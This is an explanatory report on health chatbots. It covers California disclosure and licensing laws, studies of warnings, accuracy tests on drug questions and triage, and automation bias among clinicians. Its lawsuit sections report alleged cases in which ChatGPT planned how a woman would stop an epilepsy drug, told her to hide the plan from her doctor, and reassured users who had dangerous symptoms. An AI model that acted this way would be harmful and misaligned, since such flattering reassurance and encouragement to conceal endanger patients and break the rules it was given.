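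The message must state that generative AI produced it and give clear instructions for reaching a human being, such as a healthcare provider or an employee of the clinic. The rules on placement depend on the medium:

- In a letter, email or other occasional message, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning.
- In an online chat, it must stay prominently on display throughout.
- In an audio message or call, the patient must hear it at the start and again at the end.
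- In a video, it must stay prominently on display throughout.

California's disclaimer requirement applies to each clinical message, so a clinic can't comply by telling a patient just once that it uses AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024).

No disclaimer is necessary if a licensed or certified healthcare provider, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, has read and reviewed the message. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about the antibiotic through the clinic's website. If a chatbot replies directly, the clinic must show the disclaimer throughout the conversation. If the same software drafts an email and a nurse reads and reviews it before sending it, the clinic does not have to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

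The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone check each message, which probably protects patients better than a notice would. But the law doesn't define what counts as a review, so the protection depends on how much time clinics allow for it. A nurse with 60 drafts to approve in a morning might give each one a few seconds, and the message would then reach the patient with neither a careful check nor a warning.

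AB 3030 requires the clinic to disclose that AI wrote the message, but not to say that the message may be wrong or that the patient should confirm it. The required instructions for reaching a person may well be more useful than the disclosure, because they give the patient an easy way to check the message.

State licensing authorities enforce AB 3030 against facilities and clinics, and the state's two medical boards enforce it against doctors. Its list of covered organisations doesn't include pharmacies, insurers or companies that offer chatbots directly to the public, so the law doesn't protect a patient who puts the same question to ChatGPT.

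### AI that implies it has a licence

The California Legislature's next law, *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, does apply to AI companies. The governor approved it on October 11, 2025. California already made it an offence for unlicensed people to use certain titles, letters and phrases that suggest they are licensed to practise a health profession. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), which analyses the July version of the bill, explains that the bill applies those prohibitions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or operation. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) adds that the law aims to prevent misleading claims in AI-generated health advice, reports and assessments.

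The law covers terms that imply a licence. A medication app that introduces its chatbot as "your AI pharmacist, PharmD" would be at obvious risk of breaking it, since PharmD is a pharmacy degree. It is less clear whether the law applies to a chatbot that answers a question about warfarin in a pharmacist's confident, professional tone but uses no such terms.

AB 489 bans false claims about a chatbot's qualifications, and AB 3030 requires a disclaimer. However, a consumer chatbot that never mentions its qualifications complies with AB 489 and is outside AB 3030. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, most answers from most models did not mention qualifications.

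Under existing California law, only a licensed human may practise medicine, and AI may not present itself as a physician or diagnose and treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Doctors may use AI as a tool, and the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require them to tell patients. The board advises people to check that anyone offering them care online has a current licence, and to file a complaint about any AI system that impersonates a healthcare provider.

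The same analysis covers AB 1979, a newer confidentiality bill that the governor has since signed, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Under the July version that the board analysed, a business that offers consumers a health chatbot must follow the state's medical confidentiality law as if it were a healthcare provider. This would give some Californians protection that HIPAA doesn't, but only if the company markets the chatbot as supporting health services. The board's summary mentions no new disclaimer for patients.

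### Whether warnings change what readers do

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten gave advice the researchers considered accurate and five gave inaccurate advice. Seven included a disclaimer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they trusted the advice, would follow it and would seek a second opinion.

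Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from 50% to 89% for exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% for those without. The 41% figure is doubtful, because the paper's figures for neutral and negative replies add up to less than the remaining 59%.

The quality of the advice mattered much more than the disclaimer. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points out of 7 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.1). The exchange that led the most people to seek a second opinion had a disclaimer, but in it the chatbot also told the user to ignore worsening heartburn because heartburn "is never dangerous". Two exchanges with wrong advice but no disclaimer, on chest pain and a rash, led almost as many people to do so.

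The comparison is biased against disclaimers because only one of the seven exchanges with a disclaimer gave inaccurate advice, compared with four of the eight without. People therefore had less reason to seek a second opinion after the exchanges with disclaimers, which could have hidden a real benefit in the averages. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron call their findings exploratory for these reasons. The question about second opinions is also a poor measure in some cases. One exchange about chest pain told the user to call emergency services immediately, and someone who did so would not need another opinion first.

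The study does show why a warning might be necessary. In it, 36% of participants thought it was accurate to blame a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration, while only 11% thought the inaccurate advice on heartburn was accurate. People can reject advice that clashes with what they already know, but few patients know which antibiotics interfere with warfarin. Their own judgement would probably help them less with a drug interaction than with heartburn.

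Reis and colleagues review earlier research, which has mixed results. Some of it suggests that disclaimers alone do little to change how people see a system or what they do. But in another study, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Reis and colleagues suspect that the wording matters, since "AI can make mistakes" is very different from a warning about a particular symptom.

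Labels that only identify AI as the author, like the notice in AB 3030, could do harm by making people distrust good advice. Reis and colleagues cite research in which people were more critical of medical advice with an AI label than of identical advice from a human expert. A patient might ignore a correct warning about warfarin, for example, because a machine wrote it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* describes an experiment with AI labels on nutrition advice, using a sample that matched German adults in gender, age and education. A nutrition scientist had screened the texts for quality, so the experiment couldn't test whether a label helps people spot bad advice. The researchers think labels might affect trust more when the information is poor.

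A warning can also lower trust in AI without changing how people use a particular answer. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* measures the two separately, because someone who generally trusts AI may still not rely on a given false claim. This distinction matters for surveys about disclaimers, since a patient could agree that chatbots make mistakes and still take an antibiotic that one recommended.

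More forceful warnings may not solve this. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments, none of them on health chatbots, in which some participants were told to remain sceptical and check each piece of the AI's advice, while others received only information. The instruction improved the combined performance of person and AI in one experiment. In the other three it had no effect or a slight tendency to reduce performance, and there was no improvement overall. The researchers gave the instruction only at the start, as many apps do with their disclaimers, so a reminder at the moment of decision might work better.

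Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings about the particular symptom, with a prompt to act. For a drug question, an app could put a button to call the pharmacy directly under the answer, with a note that the chatbot doesn't have the patient's blood test results. The developer could then count how many people call, which would be better evidence than asking people whether they would call.

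## Tests of chatbots on medicines and of the people who use them

How much a warning matters depends on how often a chatbot's answers are wrong and what people do with them. Most tests compare a model's answers with a reference. A few measure how well members of the public, pharmacists or doctors do when they use a model, and the model's score when tested alone is a poor predictor of their results.

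### Answers about medicines

In October 2024, Andrikyan and colleagues published a test of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They asked it ten typical patient questions about each of the 50 drugs that American doctors prescribed most, and compared its answers with the website drugs.com. According to the BMJ Group, which published the study, 126 of 484 answers (26%) contained statements that didn't match drugs.com, and 16 were completely inconsistent with it. The answers were 77% complete on average, but only 23% complete for the question "What do I have to consider when taking the drug?", which a patient might ask to find out which other medicines to avoid. The chatbot's answers were also hard to read without a university education.

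In the study, seven experts in medication safety rated 20 of Copilot's answers, which the researchers had chosen because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky. The experts judged that following the advice could cause death or severe harm in 22% of cases and mild or moderate harm in 42%. They rated the likelihood of harm separately, and thought it highly likely in 3% of cases and moderately likely in 29%. Because the sample wasn't random, the 22% can't be used to estimate how many of Copilot's answers overall could cause death or severe harm.

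Later tests of a similar kind found chatbots more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot and Google's Gemini gave highly accurate answers about cancer drugs taken by mouth, but the answers were still incomplete and hard to read. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025) covers drug questions in Thai. ChatGPT answered all the questions about side effects correctly, but all three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children, herbal supplements and identifying a drug. Each category had only about four questions, so one answer could change a score by 25 percentage points.

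Interactions are a harder test because the model has to consider every pair of drugs on a list. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025. They asked it to report only major interactions and combinations to avoid, then compared its warnings with those of UpToDate, an interaction checker that hospitals subscribe to.

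GPT-5 issued 726 warnings, about seven per patient. Only 80 (11%) concerned drug pairs in UpToDate's two most serious grades. For another 262, UpToDate recommends monitoring the patient, for 35 it recommends no action, and for 349 it lists no interaction. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate lists as a reason to consider changing the treatment.

UpToDate's editors may not have recorded every interaction among those 349 pairs. Even so, a patient who reads seven serious warnings may not notice that the one about warfarin is different. Hospitals already have this problem with conventional software. Doctors override as many as 95% of its safety alerts, according to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

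The study's overall accuracy figure, 65.5%, is less informative than the counts of warnings. It covers only the 84 patients who had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, and it measures how often GPT-5 chose the same one of the two serious grades. The count of 84 also conflicts with the paper's median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which would mean that at least half of the 101 patients had none.

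OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since then. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) tested the newer ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 set pharmacology questions for oral surgeons, some of them about drug interactions. Answering such questions is a different task from checking a real patient's full medication list.

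Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Senior pharmacists compared its statements with the official package inserts and clinical guidance. Without any documents, the model made a false statement about 42 of the prescriptions. The most common error was wrong dosing advice (19), followed by invented interactions (16) and false claims about what a drug is for (7). The team then had the software look up each drug by its code and add the relevant parts of its package insert to the model's instructions. False statements fell to 10, 8 of them about interactions, mostly on prescriptions with more than two drugs. The team didn't grade how harmful the errors were.

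Supplying documents doesn't help every model. Ong and colleagues tested how well five models found prescribing errors in invented hospital cases. Retrieving documents for the models improved the results of all but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without documents and 49% with them. The team suspects that the retrieved passages sometimes conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

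Much of the published evidence on harm comes from models that few people still use. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 wrote complete drug regimens for eight intensive-care cases. Clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of the regimens, depending on the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review from March 2026, still relies largely on tests of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. In one test it includes, ChatGPT-4 got 84% of dosage recommendations right. In another, ChatGPT answered only half of the drug enquiries accurately. These results are a useful record of how earlier models performed, but they probably understate what a 2026 model can do.

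### One missing detail

A test question normally contains all the facts the model needs, but a patient may not know which ones matter. For example, the right answer about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim) can change several times as a patient with a bladder infection adds details.

| What the patient types | A good answer |
|---|---|
| "Can I take Bactrim for a bladder infection?" | Often yes, but first, what other medicines do you take, and do you have any allergies or kidney problems? |
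| "...and I'm on warfarin." | Call the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first tablet, and keep taking the warfarin in the meantime. |
| "...and I've been taking both for four days." | Call the clinic that manages your warfarin today, because you need a blood test. |
| "...and my stools have turned black." | Go to an emergency department now, because you may be bleeding internally. |

Doctors commonly use this antibiotic for bladder infections, so a chatbot that answered the first question with a plain "yes" might get full marks in a test. But that answer could lead to bleeding in the patient on warfarin.

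Professional tools can have the same gap. The system that Liu and colleagues built checks each prescription on its own, without information about the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or kidney function. If a walk-in clinic prescribed the antibiotic and another doctor had prescribed the warfarin years before, the system would have a record of only one of the two drugs. Even if both were listed, it would lack the patient's blood test results, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some dosing decisions can't be fully judged without laboratory values.

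### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse chatbots perform when an ordinary person has to describe the problem. Their randomised trial had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants read a scenario as if it were their own, then tried to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

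Participants in three of the trial's four arms used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in the control arm could use any source they liked, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using the same models identified a relevant condition in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

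The models were very good at only one of the two tasks, identification. On that task, their users scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models did alone. On choosing a course of action, the gap was about 12 points, partly because the models were less accurate at that task to begin with.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three problems. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. Slight differences in how they worded a question could produce very different answers. The answers also often mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

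All three problems could occur with the warfarin question. The patient might ask about the antibiotic and the infection without mentioning a heart medicine they have taken for years. They might write "heart pills" instead of "warfarin" and get a vaguer answer. Or the chatbot might list eight tips, including drinking water, finishing the course and avoiding strong sun, and put "tell your doctor if you take blood thinners" seventh. A model with more medical knowledge would help little with the first problem unless it also prompted the patient to list their other medicines.

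However, the participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The scenarios also concerned symptoms, which may be harder to put into words than a question about two named drugs. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, so the trial can't show how well people would do with a current chatbot that asks more questions. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argues that developers should test such systems with diverse, real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials.

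### How urgently to seek care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. Testing began two days after the launch, when the service was running on a version of GPT-5-mini. Clinicians had written 60 cases, and the team entered each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the problem was. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct levels using published guidelines.

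For clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%) were not urgent enough, all of which advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For cases that needed only home care, 65% of answers were too urgent, usually by one level, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from 64 answers covering only four cases and two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified a sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. None of its 128 other answers, on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, understated the urgency.

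A comment from a friend or relative could also affect the advice. When two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a comment and 3.3% of those without. Most shifted answers were still within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The study didn't test questions about drugs, but a patient who types "my sister takes both of these and she's fine" might similarly get a more relaxed answer about warfarin.

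In one test case, a 27-year-old had been thinking about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared with all 16 answers when the message described only the symptoms and history, but with none when it also included normal laboratory results, although the danger was the same. Across 14 versions of seven cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. A developer who relies on such an automatic safeguard would need to test it with irrelevant details added as well as with relevant ones missing.

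OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the results were "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the service before a wider release. The test did rule out such conversations by instructing the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

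Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They ran one version of each of the 60 cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's own style, and had the models either choose a letter or answer freely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the free answers, assigning each to one of the four levels. The table shows how often the answers to the four emergency cases were not urgent enough.

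| | Model chooses a letter | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording | 21% | 50% |

The 50% is similar to the original result, but the answers behind it were more careful than the figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale had no level for "today", so the graders often recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers to patient-style messages gave advice conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

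Free-text answers don't always score worse than multiple-choice ones. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Grading can't explain the whole difference, but the results don't show how much the advice itself changed, because each format produced a new answer.

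The 17% isn't comparable with the original 52% either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had got 25% of emergencies wrong. With so few cases, the difference between 17% and 25% isn't evidence that newer models are better. The team also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

So OpenAI is right that the study doesn't show ChatGPT Health missing half of real emergencies. But in every format, the models had trouble with asthma described by symptoms alone, though a doctor who reviewed some of the answers thought the original standard was too strict for that case. The Oxford trial also weakens the company's argument about follow-up questions, because participants could converse with their chatbot and still did worse than the same models working alone from a full description.

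*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports a separate test of newer models on questions about breathing problems, with 50 answers per model on high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of the 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The researchers counted major safety errors in 4, 7 and 11 answers respectively. Ramaswamy's team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and to look at medication safety, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

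### Pharmacists and doctors with an AI assistant

Pharmacists know which details matter, so they should lose less than the public does when they use a language model. Ong and colleagues had six hospital pharmacists in Singapore look for 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases, with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The typical patient had 13 medication orders. An expert panel had decided what counted as an error and how much harm each could cause.

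The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it. Of the 29 errors that could cause serious harm, they found 66% with the model, about one and a half times their rate without it, while the model alone found 52%. The overall difference between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38), so chance could explain it.

The model also seems to have made the pharmacists worse at an important task, finding errors in dose, frequency or duration. They found 52% of these errors on their own but only 43% with its help. Ong and colleagues note that Claude had no curated, up-to-date source of dosing guidelines, and they compare the result to research in which wrong AI predictions misled radiologists. They can't confirm that Claude's mistakes misled the pharmacists in the same way, because they didn't control when the model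 was wrong.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger benefit. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the 213 prescriptions, each working with Qwen3-14B on some and alone on others. Two pharmacists with more experience had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. Working alone, the junior pharmacists caught 34 of the 62. With the model and its package inserts, they caught 61, and the average review took 1.12 minutes instead of 2.33.

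The model had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, along with 15 that were fine. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of those 15 false alarms but accepted the other 5, a third of the model's wrong advice. They also dismissed one correct warning. Because the model missed nothing, the study couldn't test the more dangerous situation, in which the model overlooks an error and a busy pharmacist assumes that no warning means no problem. None of the prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction, and most of the errors were drugs that didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, so the results don't show whether pharmacists using the model would have caught the combination of warfarin and the antibiotic.

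Other researchers have deliberately given professionals wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, and about 70% used the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Half received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter writer Patel gives average diagnostic scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. Both groups had access to AI, so the gap shows the effect of bad advice compared with good advice. It doesn't show whether the second group would have done better without AI.

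*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) included a comparison without AI. Thirty American pharmacists looked at pictures of filled prescriptions and decided whether each bottle contained the right pills. The AI was an image-recognition model, not a language model, but the pharmacists had to accept or overrule its advice, much as they would with a chatbot's. Half of them saw only its verdict on the pills, and the rest also saw how confident it was.

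The AI's false alarms clearly led pharmacists to reject more correctly filled bottles. Without AI, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of these bottles. When the AI wrongly flagged one for rejection, they accepted 81.2% if they saw only the verdict and 86.2% if they also saw its confidence. Rejecting a correct bottle would usually waste some of the pharmacy's time. Accepting the wrong pills could put the wrong drug in a patient's hands, but Lester's evidence on that mistake is limited. When the AI approved the wrong pills, pharmacists who saw only its verdict rejected them 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those who also saw its confidence. Each pharmacist faced only two such bottles, so the difference between the groups is only 2 decisions out of 30.

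Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

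A patient who calls a pharmacist to check a chatbot's answer may therefore not get a fully independent opinion. If the pharmacist consults a similar model, it could make the same mistake about warfarin. The pharmacist would do better to check an interaction database, where an editor has already entered that pair of drugs.

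## The lawsuit over a seizure drug stopped with ChatGPT's help

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. On October 27, her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she would stop taking her seizure drug lamotrigine, reassured her when she worried, and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. Wan averaged about 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, whereas most tests of chatbots grade one answer at a time.

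The parents' complaint quotes passages their lawyers selected. New York Times reporters had access to all of Wan's ChatGPT transcripts, according to Cara's *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (2026), so their reporting offers a partial check on the complaint. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

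### From a lower dose to none

Lamotrigine controlled Wan's seizures better than her earlier drugs, though she still had several a month. The drug also sometimes made it hard for her to find words. In November 2025 she learned that Amazon was laying her off, and she had until mid-February to find another job if she wanted to stay in the United States. She feared the side effects would spoil her interviews.

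In January, Wan asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose by a quarter. The chatbot called this reasonable and entirely achievable, then drew up schedules for lower doses when she asked for more, according to Times reporting summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026). Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that, given her history, he would not have considered even reducing the dose.

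According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), the parents allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT produced a day-by-day plan that took her from her full dose to nothing in 25 days, and that it later sped up the reductions.

The main danger may have been stopping lamotrigine at all, rather than stopping it too quickly. The 25-day taper was longer than the two-week minimum recommended in the drug's FDA label. But that recommendation is for doctors who have already decided that a patient should stop, and Wan was having seizures even on the full dose. A chatbot that retrieved the label and checked only the pace could have found no problem with the plan.

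On January 29, before Wan's appointment with her primary care doctor, ChatGPT told her not to mention the "Lam reduction plan", according to the complaint. She declined a blood test that would have shown that her level of the drug was falling. ChatGPT then praised her "very robust avoidance strategy", the complaint alleges.

The transcripts show that Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. WPXI reports that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the Times investigation, opens with a phone call to her father in early February during which Wan suddenly went silent. The silence lasted at least two minutes and was probably a seizure. The next day she described it to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked whether she was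 all right. ChatGPT told her not to worry too much about her health.

By February 10 she had stopped the drug completely, according to the transcripts, and was reporting fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. According to the complaint, ChatGPT attributed these to withdrawal and told her that in most cases the brain would recover to be "clearer, lighter, [and] more emotionally stable" than before. In her last days it also told her to keep taking none of the drug the next day, however hard that was. She sent her final message after 11 p.m. on February 11. She died on February 12, according to the complaint, and a family friend found her body two days later.

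### What caused the death, and OpenAI's reply

The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly with no other cause found. The family's lawyers say the level of lamotrigine in Wan's blood was about a fifth of the lowest level doctors normally aim for.

That figure supports the evidence in the transcripts that she had stopped taking the drug. It doesn't prove that stopping killed her, because this kind of death also occurs in people who take their medicine as prescribed. Frequent seizures, which Wan already had, also raise the risk. Still, withdrawing a drug that is working makes seizures more likely, so the parents' explanation is plausible. They may also have to answer the argument that Wan would have stopped the drug anyway. The transcripts help them do so, since she first asked about a modest reduction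 and voiced doubts throughout.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the death an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. According to 凤凰网, Pusateri added that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and that ChatGPT cannot replace medical care. Wan mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired on February 13, the day after the complaint says she died. GPT-4o was therefore available throughout the taper, although OpenAI already had newer models. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable and flattering.

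The reply is relevant to the risk for current ChatGPT users, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI is responsible for advice given in January. Supporting the reply also requires better evidence than tests of single questions. In the study by Reis and colleagues, GPT-4o was one of the four models that recommended a professional in nearly all their answers. A high referral rate on first questions evidently doesn't show what a model will do when someone returns to the same subject for weeks.

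The length of the conversation may be part of the problem. The model receives the earlier turns with each new message, and when many of them treat a plan as settled, it is more likely to continue with the plan than to reconsider it.

The parents also allege that writing in Chinese may have made ChatGPT less likely to refuse to give medical advice, and that OpenAI failed to warn users that its safeguards were weaker in Chinese. If they were weaker, a developer who tests only in English would not find the problem.

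### Two other suits over GPT-4o

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Nelson's parents sued OpenAI and Altman on May 12, 2026. They say ChatGPT encouraged Nelson to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). In the complaint, they say the chatbot "actively recommended" the mixture on the day of the overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). The family's lawyers also say ChatGPT suggested a dose without being asked and failed to recognise signs that Nelson was dying (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*).

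ChatGPT had been stricter at first. Virdi's *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* recounts that reporters who read 18 months of Nelson's conversations found that ChatGPT answered his early questions about drugs, in late 2023, with refusals and warnings. Those refusals came from an earlier model, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May 2024. The change of model, rather than Nelson wearing down the safeguards, could explain some or all of the difference.

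Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, survived. The court filing, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), quotes extensively from his conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2024, Winters asked why the top of one thigh tended to go numb, and GPT-4o listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025, it interpreted a prostate test result without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer, but it gives no count, and OpenAI had also updated the model between the two exchanges.

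By the summer of 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT had diagnosed Winters with a nervous system disorder and advised staying in a recliner and moving as little as possible. On July 13, Winters asked about tenderness in the groin and whether to go to hospital. ChatGPT described the tenderness as "not something dangerous". Hours later, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. According to the complaint, doctors said immobility had probably caused it.

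The medical mistakes in the three cases are different. A drug interaction checker might have helped Nelson, if it covered kratom, but it would not have flagged Winters's recliner or a patient taking less of one drug. In each case, though, the user reportedly described worrying symptoms to a chatbot that already had months of their personal history, and received reassurance.

### A default or a fixed limit

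OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. The 2025 versions include a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which covers medicine, law and finance. Under this rule, the model should help users understand their situation, be clear about its limits and recommend a professional where appropriate.

This rule is a default that someone with the right authority can change. For example, the developer of a tool for hospital pharmacists might need the model to recommend exact doses. The Model Spec also has rules that no developer or user can override, such as the ban on helping to make weapons that could kill many people.

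Making the medical rule unchangeable would not have been enough to protect Wan. A personal schedule for stopping a prescription drug is hard to describe as mere information, so if the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o was already breaking the default rule. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so no outside developer had changed that default. A press investigation of Nelson's conversations, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also concluded that OpenAI's rules should have prevented them. Companies train models to follow written rules, but the models do not always follow them.

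The main arguments for a fixed rule are that it resists pressure and is easier to enforce. A default leaves room for context, and Wan had a visa deadline, interviews and real side effects, all of which made an exception look kinder. Under a fixed rule, none of these would count as a reason to write the schedule. The rule would also be easier to test, because a single schedule would be a failure, and a developer could use separate software to block any schedule the model wrote by mistake.

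But a broad rule would keep people from getting advice they need. Lamotrigine can cause a rash that is occasionally life-threatening. Under its label, doctors should stop the drug at the first sign of a rash unless the rash clearly has another cause. A chatbot barred from discussing when to stop lamotrigine might fail to tell a patient with a new rash to call a doctor that day.

Some doctors who study AI, including Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, encourage patients to use chatbots and point to cases of lifesaving advice, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A patient's essay, *Debugging my doctor*, describes using ChatGPT to make a chart for coming off a different medicine more slowly than standard advice suggested. Unlike in Wan's case, the patient showed the chart to the prescriber, who agreed to it and kept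 prescribing accordingly. The patient believes the usual approach would have made the symptoms worse and argues against restricting access, but one person's account can't show how often this goes well.

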